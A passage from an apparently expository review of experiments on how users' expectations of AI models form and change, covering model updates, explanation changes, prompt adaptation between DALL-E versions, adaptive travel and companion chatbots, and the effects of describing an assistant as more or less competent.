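Wang and Yin also recruited paid online workers, who judged 30 cases each. For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. After 15 cases, Wang and Yin told them that the model was being updated. Participants filled in a questionnaire and waited another ten seconds, which was meant to make the update feel real. In the last 15 cases, everybody got the same predictions, which the old model would also have made. Only the highlighted features differed between groups.

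In the first experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few of them were likely to know much about. The old model repeatedly showed three simple patterns, such as predicting "poisonous" for a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. After the update, one group saw both features the old model would have highlighted, another usually saw one of them, and a third usually saw neither. The average overlap with the old explanations was 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

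The second experiment was about whether borrowers would default on a loan, which most people have some idea about how to judge. In a pilot study, 184 workers had rated income, credit score and loan size as the most relevant facts, and the borrower's state and the months in which the loan and the borrower's first credit account began as the least relevant. Wang and Yin used these ratings to create two versions of the experiment. In the first, the model's explanations started out odd, for instance that a borrower would repay because he lived in California and had opened his first account in August, and the update replaced them with more sensible ones. In the second, the explanations started out sensible and became odd. The overlaps were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.07 in the first version and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.03 in the second.

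The table compares people whose explanations changed almost completely with people whose explanations stayed the same. The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Participants analysed | Reliance | Subjective trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, reasons became more sensible | 394 | No reliable effect | +0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | +0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) |
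| Loans, reasons became less sensible | 412 | No reliable effect | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) |

In the loan tasks, people liked the updated model more when its reasons agreed with what they already believed, and less when they disagreed. The effects on trust were uncertain in the full samples, as both intervals just included zero. They were larger among participants who had correctly answered all three questions about how the old model worked. In that group, trust rose by 0.523 standard deviations when the reasons improved and fell by 0.521 when they got worse, and neither interval included zero.

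Only 27% to 29% of the participants in each sample answered all three questions correctly, even though Wang and Yin had chosen the cases to make the patterns easy to learn. Most participants therefore had at best a partial mental model that the update could contradict. Reliance didn't reliably change among the better-informed participants either, so this doesn't explain the lack of change.

The researchers could still have missed a small effect on reliance. They measured reliance as the share of final answers that matched the AI's, which includes cases where the person had already chosen the same answer alone. In a further analysis of the better-informed participants in the loan tasks, those who felt the explanations had moved closer to their own knowledge also tended to follow the AI more.

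Among the better-informed participants, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations were also more likely to think the new model was more accurate. They had no way to check this, because Wang and Yin never told them whether a prediction was right. The researchers suspect that people are used to new versions of products being better and assume the same of an AI.

Wang and Yin's result for reliance is compatible with that of the Marvin game. Marvin's update changed where it made errors, and players lost money whenever they accepted a new one. Wang and Yin changed only the explanations and left the advice the same, so participants who kept following the AI weren't making a mistake. The studies also measured different outcomes, with Bansal and colleagues looking at what the player and Marvin earned together and Wang and Yin at whether people followed and trusted the AI.

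A real update will often change both the errors and the explanations. The worst combination would probably be new errors with more convincing explanations, since users would feel more confident when they should be checking more. Neither experiment tested this, but it seems a realistic risk with chatbots, which can give a plausible reason for almost any answer.

### How quickly people notice that advice has got worse

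Marvin became more accurate overall, which could have made its new errors harder to notice. People might adjust quickly to an AI that simply became much worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed data from a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues that included such a change. A hundred people made 30 decisions with an AI adviser, giving their own answer first and a final one after seeing the advice. After the 20th decision, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for another.

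The first group's final choices were good 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the advice got worse. That fell to 20.8% in the next five decisions, roughly the quality of the advice, and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. Liu found no comparable drop in the answers people gave before seeing the advice, so the chess problems hadn't just become harder. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough for an individual comparison, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their previous level by the end.

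Few product updates would make an assistant this much worse, and ten decisions are too few to show whether people would eventually have recovered. But if people take more than five decisions to start coping with advice that is usually bad, they could take far longer to notice a version that is right slightly more often than the old one but wrong in some cases the old one got right.

Becoming more sceptical of everything after an update can lead people to reject good advice. Liu also re-analysed an experiment in which 244 people made judgements about art with help from an AI that was wrong in 5 of 24 cases. People who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). The relationship was weaker in a similar experiment on skin conditions, whose 223 participants had an average of over 15 years' experience in dermatology. Their expertise may have helped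 them reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice, although the tasks also differed.

People might judge an update more accurately if they could see the old and new versions side by side. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected moves they disagreed with, and the software then picked a new version of the agent that agreed better with the corrections. In most groups, the participant chose whether to keep the new version. Participants went through this process five times. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. The analysis included 280 people.

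Some participants watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected, while others watched them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 test grids, the first group made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second. So the first group accepted most of the harmful updates despite the warning. They were better than the second group at telling which version did better on the grid they had corrected, but that grid was a poor guide to the rest.

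Many people presumably test a new version of a chatbot by giving it a request they know well. A good answer shows that the new version still handles that request, but they may take it as evidence that the update is good in general.

Participants found the two kinds of comparison about equally satisfying, so asking them which they preferred would not have shown which one worked. Another group saw only a notice that the agent had changed, with no comparison, and had to accept every update, much like users of most consumer apps. Their agents finished with an average score of 8.11, while the agents of people who saw the most revealing grids averaged 9.77.

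Participants in Solomon and colleagues' study had helped bring about each update, which may have made them more willing to believe in it than users would be if the update came from a provider. The method also requires knowing where two versions differ most. The researchers could calculate this because they had a scoring rule for their grids. A chatbot provider could do it for tasks with clear right answers, but it would be much harder for writing or general advice.

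### Old prompts on a new image generator

People who use a generative model also learn how to phrase requests, and an update can make some of that knowledge obsolete. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this knowledge matters in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they asked 2,059 people to recreate a picture as closely as possible by prompting an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment. The analysis covers 1,893 of the participants.

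The researchers randomly gave each person one of three systems without saying which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. With rewriting, which was on by default for developers, the language model GPT-4 rewrote the user's prompt before the image generator received it. Software then measured how similar each image was to the target.

People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. The difference was 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations, which is fairly small. To find out where it came from, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, the total gain splits into two parts:

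> total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The first bracket is what users gain without changing how they write prompts, which was 0.0084, or about half of the total. The second is the extra gain from prompts written for the new model, which was 0.0079. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the additional words seemed to be useful description. These prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so they worked because the new model could use the detail.

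People who kept their old way of writing prompts would have missed about half the benefit of the upgrade, but on average they would still have been better off than before. The effect was much milder than in the Marvin game, where players who kept old habits after an incompatible update lost money. One likely reason is that users can quickly compare an image with the target and try again if it's wrong, so a failed prompt wastes only one attempt. Some individual prompts may also have done worse on the new model even though the average improved.

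Adapting didn't require special expertise. People at all levels of performance gained from prompts written for DALL-E 3, with no reliable difference between stronger and weaker performers. The improvement in the model itself helped weaker performers more.

However, nobody in this experiment experienced an update. Each person used one system for less than half an hour, so the DALL-E 3 users had no old habits to unlearn. Someone who had used DALL-E 2 for a year might have taken longer to discover that the new model could handle more detail. Both generators are also old, and the half-and-half split may not hold for current ones. None of these experiments replaced a chatbot with a newer version after people had learned its strengths and weaknesses.

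Chat logs give some indication of how people would respond. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, the 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had settled into very similar phrasing by their last few sessions with the older model. After switching, they varied their phrasing about as much as new users do in their first few sessions, so they seem to have started experimenting again. But they had knowingly chosen to try a new model, and the logs don't show whether the new phrasing got them better answers.

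In Jahani and colleagues' third group, GPT-4 automatically rewrote users' prompts to improve them and save users this effort. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the researchers couldn't switch the rewriting off completely for the group that was meant to go without it. The third group still did slightly better than the DALL-E 2 users. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning.

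The participants wanted to copy a particular image, and the details that rewriting added to their prompts took them further from it. They also didn't know that anything was changing their prompts, so if an unwanted tree appeared, they could reasonably have blamed their own wording and changed a prompt that had been fine. Rewriting might well help someone who wants an attractive picture but has only a vague idea of what should be in it.

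## Experiments with conversational agents that adapt to the user

The automatic rewriting in Jahani and colleagues' experiment worked the same way for every user. A conversational agent can also behave differently with different people, either by guessing what each person wants or by letting them choose. Users don't have to learn how the agent works if it guesses right, because it already does what they expect, but a wrong guess creates an expectation mismatch that a fixed agent might have avoided.

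### An agent that guesses how much guidance a user wants

The business-travel agent that Vanderlyn and colleagues built uses a person's first message to decide between a direct answer and guidance. Experts on the subject had written everything the agent could say and arranged it in a branching graph with 123 entries. If the user seems to want guidance, the agent goes through the graph step by step. If the user seems to have a specific question, it works as follows:

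1. It finds the 15 entries most similar to the question.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picks out the entries that could answer it.
3. If several remain, the agent asks only the follow-up questions it needs to choose between them.

Two participants had the same task of finding out how to book a hotel. One typed "book a trip" and had to answer questions about permission and destination and read rules about forms and travel warnings, in a conversation that took 16 turns. The other typed "I want to know how to book a hotel", answered one question and got the information after five turns. Both rated the length of the conversation as about right.

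The researchers compared this agent with two fixed ones that used the same texts. The single-answer agent returned the entry most similar to the user's question and never asked anything. The step-by-step agent always showed every entry along the path. Each of the 63 participants was randomly assigned one agent and had three conversations with it. The first was about a general topic, the second about a simple question, and the third about a question that depended on details of the trip, such as how much they could claim for staying with a brother in France. The experiment produced 180 usable conversations.

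| Agent | Participants | Right answer found | Average turns | Trust (1–5) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 22 | 80.65% | 10.61 | 3.38 | 66.67 |
| Single-answer | 21 | 57.38% | 2.26 | 2.83 | 57.73 |
| Step-by-step | 20 | 46.43% | 15.05 | 3.15 | 58.43 |

The significance test for success treated each conversation as independent, although most people contributed three, so it somewhat overstates the certainty of the result. The adaptive agent's lead is large enough that it would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

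Usability, like trust, did not differ significantly. Users' ratings of how well the agent answered were also close, at 2.94 out of 4 for the adaptive agent and 2.86 for the step-by-step one, even though one group succeeded far more often. People who don't know the travel rules can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, so these ratings may reflect how the conversation felt more than whether it worked.

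### What users expected, before and after

Before the conversations, participants rated eight statements about what chatbots can do and described their expectations in their own words. These expectations conflicted, so no single fixed agent could have satisfied everyone. Some people wanted highly detailed answers and others concise ones. Some expected a formal tone and others a casual one. Some thought they would get only the generic information on a company's website, while others expected advice on the best options for them.

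Afterwards, participants rated the same statements about the agent they had used. The ratings changed significantly only for the fixed agents. Users of the single-answer agent had expected that they could ask a vague question and get help narrowing it down, but their agreement with this fell by 2.19 points on a five-point scale. They also became less likely to expect a longer exchange and more likely to expect only general answers. Users of the step-by-step agent lowered their rating of its ability to understand ordinary language by 1.15 points.

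Vanderlyn and colleagues concluded that the adaptive agent had stayed in line with its users' expectations. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because with only 22 people a real change may not be statistically significant. One rating for the adaptive agent did rise by 0.71 points. Also, an agent that understands ordinary language well will meet users' expectations on that point whether or not it adapts.

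An earlier version of the study, *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024), found a different pattern. Users of an adaptive agent changed significantly in two favourable ways, becoming more likely to expect personalised answers and less likely to think they needed a specific question. Users of the step-by-step agent showed no significant changes, which the researchers suggested was because they had expected little to begin with. So a stable rating can mean that the agent met either high or low expectations.

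A change in expectations is not necessarily harmful either. A user who learns that the single-answer agent can't handle vague questions has a more accurate mental model of it and can use it better next time.

### Was it the adaptation that helped?

The adaptive agent in the 2025 study used a language model to interpret what people wrote, whereas the fixed agents used a simpler measure of how similar two texts are, so the agents differed in more than whether they adapted. In one conversation, a user asked the step-by-step agent how much they could claim for accommodation, and it replied by asking what emergency they were experiencing. That conversation failed because the agent misunderstood the question, not because it gave more or less guidance than the user wanted.

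The 2024 version helps separate the two explanations. Its adaptive agent used only a small language model, trained by trial and error on example questions, and shared a text-similarity model with the fixed agents. It still succeeded in 77.05% of conversations, compared with 57.38% for the single-answer agent and 43.94% for the step-by-step agent. Better language understanding from GPT-4o-mini therefore can't account for most of the advantage.

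But both adaptive agents could also do things that neither fixed agent could. The single-answer agent couldn't ask about a user's trip, and the step-by-step agent couldn't skip irrelevant entries. On questions that depended on personal details, the 2024 adaptive agent succeeded 57.89% of the time, compared with 25.00% and 22.73% for the fixed agents. An agent that asked all users only the necessary follow-up questions might have done just as well without guessing their preferences.

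To test the guess itself, researchers would need to keep the agent's abilities the same and sometimes give people the opposite of what they seemed to want. If those users did worse, the match between agent and user would matter. Without this comparison, the result shows that a flexible agent beat two rigid ones, but not whether fitting the agent to the person helped.

The questionnaire results were also unstable between the two versions. The figures for the single-answer agent are identical in both, so the researchers appear to have reused that group. They recruited a new group for the step-by-step agent, whose design seems not to have changed, yet its usability score rose from 36.93 to 58.43 and its trust rating from 2.61 to 3.15. This rise in trust is about as large as the biggest difference between agents in the 2025 study. Success changed by less than three percentage points, so it is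 the more reliable result.

Vanderlyn and colleagues contrasted the 2024 findings with Bansal and colleagues' work because adaptation had not made the human and the AI less successful. The studies don't really conflict, however, because only Marvin's players had learned habits that a change could disrupt. We can't infer from the travel agent result what would happen if an agent that someone had used for months began to adapt.

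### Eighty-eight comparisons

Vanderlyn and colleagues also asked whether users' initial expectations affected their conversations. For each of the three agents, they compared users who held an expectation with users who didn't, covering eight expectations and four outcomes: the conversation's actual length, its success, and users' ratings of both. This left 88 comparisons out of a possible 96, because in two cases nearly everyone shared the expectation.

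Eight of the 88 tests were significant at the 5% level, and the researchers mention no correction for running so many. About four would be expected by chance. If the tests were independent, eight or more would be significant by chance about 7% of the time. They aren't independent, since many involve the same people and related outcomes, so the 7% figure is only a rough guide.

In the clearest of the eight results, users of the single-answer agent who expected answers specific to their situation found the right answer 39 percentage points less often than those who didn't. This makes sense, because the agent couldn't ask about their situation. But other results fit poorly with the idea that mismatches cause the harm. Users of the adaptive agent who expected only general answers succeeded about 25 points more often than other users, although this agent could give specific ones. People who expected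 a long exchange with the single-answer agent found their conversations longer than others did, although one would expect them to seem too short.

Some of the results also depend on what counts as having an expectation. In 2024 Vanderlyn and colleagues counted anyone who rated a statement at least 3 out of 5, including people who neither agreed nor disagreed. By that rule, users who expected a long exchange did significantly worse with the single-answer agent. In 2025 they raised the threshold to 4, and the difference in success reversed and shrank to less than half a point, apparently among the same people. The result for personalised answers deserves more confidence because it was significant both times.

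Even that result may not be due to the expectation itself. The study measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so people who expected personalised answers may also have phrased their questions differently. Experiments can avoid this problem by describing the same agent in different ways.

### Letting users choose how formal the agent is

An agent can also adapt its wording. Vanderlyn and Vu (2025), in *It's What You Say and How You Say It*, gave the three travel agents from the 2024 study four levels of formality. They used a language model to write three new versions of the original text, two less formal and one more formal, and edited them by hand so that all four contained the same information. The most casual version might say "other fees" where the original said "ancillary costs".

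The 66 participants saw an example of each level and chose the one they thought most suitable for a travel chatbot. The agent then used that level in all three conversations. This is user-directed customisation, although Vanderlyn and Vu call it linguistic adaptation. They compared the results with those of the participants from 2024, who had seen only the original text.

| Agent | Success, original text | Success, chosen formality | Trust, original text | Trust, chosen formality |
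|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 77.05% | 89.06% | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Single-answer | 57.38% | 63.08% | 2.83 | 3.07 |
| Step-by-step | 43.94% | 54.84% | 2.61 | 2.55 |

Across the three agents, the odds of success were about 1.6 times as high with the chosen formality (95% confidence interval: 1.01 to 2.5). The type of agent had a larger effect, with the odds of success for the adaptive agent about 3.3 times those for the single-answer agent and 5.2 times those for the step-by-step agent. People who had chosen the formality also rated their answers as more complete and were more likely to report disliking nothing. Trust and usability did not change significantly.

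The effect of formality is uncertain because the two groups took part at different times and participants were not randomly assigned. The lower end of the confidence interval is also barely above 1, so some other small difference between the groups could explain the result.

Twenty of the 66 participants chose the level that kept the original text, so they read the same wording as the comparison group. If these 20 also did better, the improvement must have come from something other than the wording, such as the act of choosing or a difference between the groups. Vanderlyn and Vu had too few participants to analyse each level separately. Simpler wording could also have helped people who chose a casual version, whether or not it matched their taste.

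In their pilot study, thirty people first said how formal they would like a travel chatbot to be, on a scale from "very formal" to "very casual", and later picked the most suitable of four sample texts. The two answers didn't correlate well, probably because people understood "formal" differently. An agent that asked users to describe their preferences could therefore follow their answers faithfully and still get the style wrong.

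### Copying the user's style without saying so

People in conversation often pick up each other's use of small words such as pronouns and articles, and this tends to go with greater rapport. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested whether people like a chatbot that does the same. In their preregistered experiment, 162 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes.

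Half of the participants used a chatbot with one fixed style, which its instructions described as helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the other half, software analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the chatbot a style to use, such as casual and social. Participants didn't know which version they had.

Brandt and Wang also varied how much control people had over the chatbot's picture. One group saw no picture, a second chose one of seven animals, and a third described a character that an image generator then drew. They randomly assigned each person to one of the six combinations of style and picture.

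People rated the chatbot with the fixed style as more adaptive than the one that adapted (4.14 versus 3.74 out of 5, on average). They were also more satisfied with it and found it more personal and more human-like. Its advantage in trust was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and there was no significant difference in rapport, engagement or the sense of talking to someone who was present. The effects were small, with style accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in satisfaction. None of the differences in the seven main outcomes would remain significant after a standard correction for testing all seven.

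Brandt and Wang use expectancy violation theory to explain their result. Users expect a conversational partner to have a stable character, so a style that shifts from one reply to the next may seem incoherent even if each shift brings it closer to their own. This could well be right, but Brandt and Wang didn't vary stability separately from mimicry. The extra instructions might have made the replies worse, or people might have liked "moderately formal" better than their own style.

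It is also unclear how much the adaptive chatbot mimicked its users. On average, its use of small words was no closer to the user's than the fixed chatbot's was, but the match faded less over the conversation. The experiment tested only one method of adjusting style, so it can't rule out that a better one would please people.

Brandt and Wang recommend visible choices over hidden mimicry, partly because people who had created a picture felt more rapport than those who had picked an animal from a gallery (3.96 and 3.53 out of 5). Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so creating a picture might have raised rapport slightly or picking from a gallery might have lowered it slightly. People who picked an animal were more likely to talk about the AI system itself, and such conversations tended to have less rapport.

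The two kinds of adaptation also changed different features, since users controlled the picture and the software controlled the style. A direct test of hidden mimicry against visible choice would let some users set the style themselves and have the software copy the style of other users, with and without telling them.

### Sliders for an assistant's personality

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let users control a chatbot's style with eight sliders for traits such as respectfulness, liveliness and willingness to help. Sixty participants set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then move one after each reply. They discussed three situations with the chatbot: stress before a deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team they had to lead.

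Participants' preferences depended on the situation and often changed within a conversation of six exchanges. When discussing the nightmare, 63.3% of participants moved sliders back and forth in response to what the chatbot said. In the leadership task, the largest group (48.3%) mostly kept their initial settings. People wanted a helpful chatbot in all three situations, but depth and engagement were more prominent in their final settings for the nightmare than for the team problem. An agent that learned someone's preferences from one kind of task could therefore apply them where they don't fit.

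Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted automated systems in general, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval: 0.15 to 0.40). The study does not show that the sliders caused this difference, because the two ratings were about different things and no group used the same chatbot without sliders. Participants may simply have liked talking to the chatbot.

In a larger experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, a second received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days, but this had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation.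 Without the third version, researchers could easily have attributed the whole change to personalisation. Personalisation did somewhat affect how people sought advice and shared information about themselves.

The sliders also didn't always help people predict what the chatbot would do. A quarter of Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' participants said that moving them had little effect, and one found it hard to imagine the combined result of all eight. Some unexpectedly ended up with a chatbot they found unpleasant or a little rude, even though they had chosen every setting themselves.

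### Visibility, control or fit with expectations

The most convincing improvement came from the travel agent, which adapted without notifying users, so adaptation can help even when users can't see or control it. They could influence that agent only through the way they wrote. Vanderlyn and colleagues therefore concluded that an agent doesn't need the deliberate teaching that Kim and Lim's participants provided, as long as it adapts the way users expect.

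Showing users a chatbot's personality may be useful, but perhaps less so than higher trust ratings suggest. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), some users saw a visualisation of the personality of a chatbot they had designed. They trusted the chatbot more than users without the visualisation did (5.60 compared with 5.13), but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. Like a more convincing explanation after an update, such a display could raise trust without helping users predict what the assistant will do.

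Fit with expectations seems the best of the three explanations. The travel agent responded to a request the user had just made, whereas users of the style-copying chatbot may have expected a companion to stay the same. Fit may also matter for how an assistant uses personal information. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared an agent that personalised its behaviour regardless of users' privacy preferences with one that respected them and one that didn't personalise at all. People trusted the first agent least and the other two about equally. Personalisation therefore reduced trust little when it respected what people wanted to keep private.

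This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. If researchers call every successful adaptation a good fit and every failure a mismatch, no result could prove them wrong. To test the explanation, they would have to measure what each person expects, then randomly give some people an agent that matches those expectations and others one that doesn't. Telling half of each group about the adaptation would also separate the effect of fit from that of visibility. None of these experiments used this design.

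The travel agent changed which information people received, and this helped them find the right answer. The companion chatbot changed only its tone, and Brandt and Wang measured only how people felt about a conversation that had no right answer. Hidden mimicry might not affect success in a practical task, while an agent that guesses how much guidance people need could annoy someone who just wants to chat.

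Stability could matter as well. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) asked 90 people to rate messages encouraging them to exercise. Software fitted some of the messages to each person's results on a personality test, which stayed the same throughout. Participants didn't rate these messages any better than the others, but they don't seem to have disliked them. Those who received a larger share of fitted messages gave more favourable ratings overall. This is weak evidence for a gradual benefit, because the share depended on which messages the software sent and the researchers didn't assign it. The messages were also one-way, so participants had no conversation in which they could notice a change of style.

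None of these experiments covers a problem that could arise when an assistant adapts over a long period. Suppose an accountant always wants short answers about tax, so over several months the assistant gradually stops including explanations. She then asks about pensions, which she knows much less about, and gets an equally short answer that leaves out an important exception. Short answers suited her earlier questions, so she has no particular reason to suspect that this one is incomplete.

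## Experiments that change the expectation and not the assistant

To isolate the effect of an expectation, researchers can give everyone the same assistant and randomly vary how they describe it. If the groups then rate it differently or get different results, the description is the likely cause.

An expectation set by a sentence on a screen is probably weaker than one formed over months of use. The results therefore apply more directly to advertisements, product names and release notes than to habits.

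### A toddler or a trained professional

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told people that a travel chatbot was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group got no description. Other people had already rated the toddler and the teenager as less competent than the executive and the professional, and the toddler and the professional as warmer than the teenager and the executive. Participants then chatted with the chatbot to choose flights and a hotel for a trip from Montreal.

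In this Wizard-of-Oz study, five customer-support workers wrote the replies using a fixed database of flights and hotels, without knowing which description each participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140.

| Average rating (1–5) | Low-competence descriptions | High-competence descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
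| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the agent | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who had expected little liked the agent more after using it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. They add that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent agent makes mistakes. Their data don't really show this, because usability ratings rose on average in both groups, though by less among people who had read a high-competence description.

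A second experiment used five descriptions of increasing competence, from toddler to trained professional, with about 20 people for each. Intention to keep using the agent was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but scores for the four descriptions above toddler did not differ significantly from one another. Low expectations may therefore help only when they are so low that few companies would want to set them.

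The last row of the table comes from 80 people who read a description but never used the agent. They were much less interested in trying the low-competence versions, so a modest description could please the people who try a product but discourage most others from trying it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, presenting the agent as competent to attract people and then lowering expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the agent introduce itself as a trainee.

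This conflict should be milder for an update, since the provider is talking to people who already use the product. But a modest announcement wouldn't encourage people to retry tasks they had given up on.

Describing the agent as warm had no such drawback. It made people more interested in trying the agent and more willing to cooperate with it, and they wrote more to it (101 words on average, compared with 82). The description didn't significantly affect their intention to keep using the agent.

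### Expecting a human or an expert

A description can also raise expectations that the agent then fails to meet. Mark Grimes, Ryan Schuetzler and Justin Scott Giboney told some of their 175 participants that they were talking to a human and others that it was a machine, and gave each a chatbot with either good or poor conversational skills. According to Bauer College of Business' *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction* (2021), an article from Grimes's university, people expected more of a supposed human and rated the more skilled chatbot more highly. Breaking an expectation affected ratings more than meeting one, and people with low expectations reacted less when the chatbot did worse than they expected. The article doesn't give the size of these effects.

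Minjin Rheu and colleagues found something similar with a chatbot for emotional support, in a lab experiment described by City University of Hong Kong. When the chatbot responded to what people had told it, they rated it well whether or not the researchers had labelled it an expert. When it gave only generic feedback, the expert label lowered its ratings.

The older evidence on bad surprises is mixed, however. *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with agents that had a visible body. An unexpectedly bad experience was no worse for people's judgements than a bad one they had expected.

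High expectations can also improve people's impressions. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people shared more about themselves and felt more supported when they believed a chatbot was human. *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* describes an experiment in which everyone used the same conversational AI, but the researchers told them different things about its motives. People who believed it cared about them found it more trustworthy and thought it performed better. That comparison is based partly on what people came to believe, not only on what the researchers told them, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

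### Overselling and underselling real models

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with real language models. Each of the 162 participants used one of three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, or one of three Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. These six models covered a wide range of ability, though newer models have since replaced them all.

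First, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw the model they would actually use, another third saw a better model from the same company (the "oversold" group), and the rest saw a worse one (the "undersold" group). Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

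Before starting, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. Khadpe and colleagues found the reverse, that the people with the lowest expectations ended up with the highest opinion of the agent.

The size of the surprise may explain the difference. An agent that planned a holiday competently was an obvious surprise to people who expected it to behave like a toddler. It is much harder to tell from three short tasks whether a model is the best or second best in its family, so people may have relied on what they had read on the page. Most product updates are probably closer to this second case.

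The groups also used different models, so some of the change in average ratings could reflect real differences in quality. Two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family, and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. Morabito and colleagues accounted for this in a further analysis and still found that the more they had oversold the model, the more its ratings fell.

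The model's actual ability reliably affected the quality of people's work, but the description had no reliable effect. A modest effect is still possible. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30), although the human raters agreed with one another no better.

The description did affect how people worked on the phrases. Oversold participants sent more messages, but shorter ones, and what they submitted was about twice as close to the model's wording. Undersold participants wrote longer messages and contributed more ideas. This task always came last, so the difference could be due to the task being open-ended or to the time people had already spent with the model.

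Morabito and colleagues offer a good explanation for why expectations changed behaviour but not results. In their tasks, the model produced usable text or prompts almost regardless of how people asked. When people instead have to decide whether to accept advice, too much trust leads directly to wrong decisions. A misleading description would therefore be more dangerous for the clerk who accepts suggested bookings than for someone drafting a message with a chatbot.

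Changes in people's opinion of the model were also unrelated to the quality of their work. They were related to whether people felt the model had met their expectations and to how capable they felt using it. Some connection is unsurprising, because these are all self-reports from the same people. Still, these results suggest that a provider can't use satisfaction ratings to find out whether an update has improved users' results.

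### When an AI teammate does better than expected

*Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a teammate exceeds or falls short of the trust people initially placed in it. With an AI teammate, people's intention to trust it fell in both cases, whereas human teammates gained trust when they exceeded expectations and lost it when they fell short. This result differs from the experiments so far, which suggest that a pleasant surprise is at worst harmless.

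Lower trust also made people less willing to work with the teammate. This conflicts with Khadpe and colleagues' finding that people were more eager to keep using an agent that had greatly exceeded their expectations. Perhaps people need to predict what an AI teammate will do, and after even a good surprise they may feel they can't, whereas a travel agent only has to find a suitable trip. Both studies measured stated intentions, so neither shows whether surprises affect team performance.

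### Telling users what the assistant can do

A provider could try to prevent mismatches by explaining the assistant's abilities during use. *Transparent Conversational Agents* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a spoken recipe finder. The researchers recruited 56 people and analysed data from 52, who each had three conversations with one of two versions of the recipe finder.

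When the basic version failed to understand something, it asked the person to repeat it. The other version explained what had gone wrong and what it could do instead. It also pointed out useful features at relevant moments. For example, it told someone who had added three ingredients one at a time that they could add several at once.

After each conversation, participants judged whether the agent had each of six abilities, four real and two invented. The score ran from −6 (all wrong) to 6 (all right).

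| Version | After first conversation | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.65 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| Explained its abilities | 2.38 | 2.46 | 3.73 |

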